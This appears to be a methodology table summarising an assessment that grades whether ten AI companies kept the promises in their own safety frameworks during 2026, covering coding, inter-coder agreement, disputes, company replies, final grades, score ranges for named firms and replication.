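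| Claim | The grades show whether published evidence indicates that 10 companies kept the promises in their own safety frameworks. They are not findings about legal compliance. |
| Evidence | The assessment covers conduct from 1 January to 30 September 2026, under the framework in force when the company acted. Searchers saved 412 documents. |
| Codebook | The author froze version 1.3 on 12 October, after a pilot on 50 other pairs. Adjudication added six rules, and coders regraded 74 pairs. |
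| Grading | Two coders, one from outside the drafting team, each graded all 300 pairs alone. |
| Agreement | The coders gave the same code on 230 pairs (77%). Alpha was 0.77 for whether a pair could be graded and 0.82 for the grades themselves (ordinal; 95% interval 0.70 to 0.90, from resampling companies). Agreement was 85% on "met", 72% on "partly met" and 85% on "not met". |
| Disputes | The 70 disputes came from 18 slips, 14 missed passages, 27 unclear rules and 11 ambiguous promises. The adjudicator also reviewed 50 agreed pairs and changed 2. |
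| Language model | One dated model version checked all 300 pairs after the coders had finished. Its output led the assessor to reopen 26 agreed pairs and change 5. |
| Company replies | Seven companies replied, which raised 9 grades. A recheck of 60 favourable grades lowered 3. |
| Final grades | 90 met, 62 partly met, 72 not met, 11 published as ranges, 47 no evidence found, 18 not applicable. |
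| Scores | Norvane 64–75%, Tarvin 58–75%, Ostrel 28–45%. The lower figure counts missing evidence as failure and the higher one as success. Norvane and Tarvin are too close to rank. |
| Replication | A second team regraded 60 random pairs. It matched 49 final grades with the original folders and 43 with its own search. |
| Conflicts of interest | No coder or adjudicator has worked for a graded company or taken its money since 2022. |
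| Files | The assessor has published the documents, codebook, original grades, reasons, adjudication log, weights, prompts and raw outputs. |
| Changes since the cut-off | Norvane adopted a new framework on 3 November. Its grades still describe its conduct under the old one. |
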